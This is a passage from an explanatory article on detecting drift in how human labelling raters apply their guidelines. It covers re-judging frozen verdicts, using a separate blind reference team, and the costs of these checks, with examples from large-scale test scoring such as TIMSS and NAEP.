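The organisation could detect that rise if it had stored its verdicts from a year ago unchanged, along with the guidelines then in force. Raters would judge a random sample of the old items again, mixed into their normal work, and the organisation would compare the new verdicts with the old ones. Unlike a rewritten answer key, the stored verdicts can't shift along with the raters. However, they don't cover new kinds of content, and raters may remember some items.

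A separate reference team can judge new content. Its members would learn the task from the written guidelines, attend no joint sessions, and never see the pool's labels. They would then judge a random sample of the pool's current items blind. The comparison works like the ones between separate pairs of observers in the 1970s experiments. But a reference team can drift too, so it should also judge the frozen items from time to time. Under unchanged rules, the two comparisons together narrow down where a shift came from:

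| Pool and its frozen verdicts | Pool and reference team | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Differ | Differ | Something within the pool, such as its sessions |
| Differ | Agree | Something that reached both groups, such as a popular AI tool |
| Agree | Differ | Drift in the reference team, or a difference that was there from the start |

None of these patterns shows which group is right, so even the first row may describe an improvement.

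The reference team also has to be separate in practice. TIMSS has scorers in different countries mark the same English-language answers, which comes close to using reference teams. But representatives of all the countries attend the same international training, where they score practice answers and resolve any differences through discussion. A mistaken reading adopted there could spread to every country without showing up in the comparison. A labelling company would have the same problem if its reference team took questions to the pool's moderator or used the same chatbot as the pool.

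### What the checks cost

The main drawback of a staggered session is delay. If the session corrects a real mistake, the waiting raters keep making it. Suppose those 20 raters each judge 200 items a day. With a 7-point gap, about 2,800 verdicts would differ over ten working days, or 560 over two. That may be acceptable for a rule about an answer's tone, but not for one about instructions that could get someone hurt. In an urgent case, the organisation should tell everyone at once and rely on frozen verdicts and the reference team to check the effect.

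During the delay, the two halves of the pool also label items using different readings of the guidelines. If the organisation records the date and guideline version for each label, and whether the rater had attended the meeting, it can later relabel the affected items or leave them out.

The extra verdicts also cost money. Two rounds of 50 items for 40 raters come to 4,000 verdicts, or about 67 paid hours at a minute each. A good session needs blind verdicts anyway, so the first round isn't entirely an extra cost. Regular checks can use a small sample. NAEP has had second scorers mark 25% of answers in its smaller national samples but only 5% in its large state samples. Retesting also takes staff time. Ontario's annual test needed people to score the cases and help anyone who failed, so Barwick and colleagues hoped to show that a test every two or three years would be enough.

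Reference raters can also fall behind legitimate rule changes. If the company decides in March to allow medical slang, a team still using February's guidelines will disagree with the pool because the two are following different rules. To prevent this, the company can send the team each dated change in writing, without the discussion that led to it. If the team and the pool then apply the new rule differently, the written version may have left out something that people settled in the meeting.

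Some changes are too large for any comparison with the past. NCES reports no cross-year agreement for the 2008 arts assessment, because scoring procedures had changed, or for the 2011 writing assessment, the first that pupils took on computers. A labelling project that rewrites a rule completely would likewise have to collect new blind verdicts before it could detect drift under the new rule.
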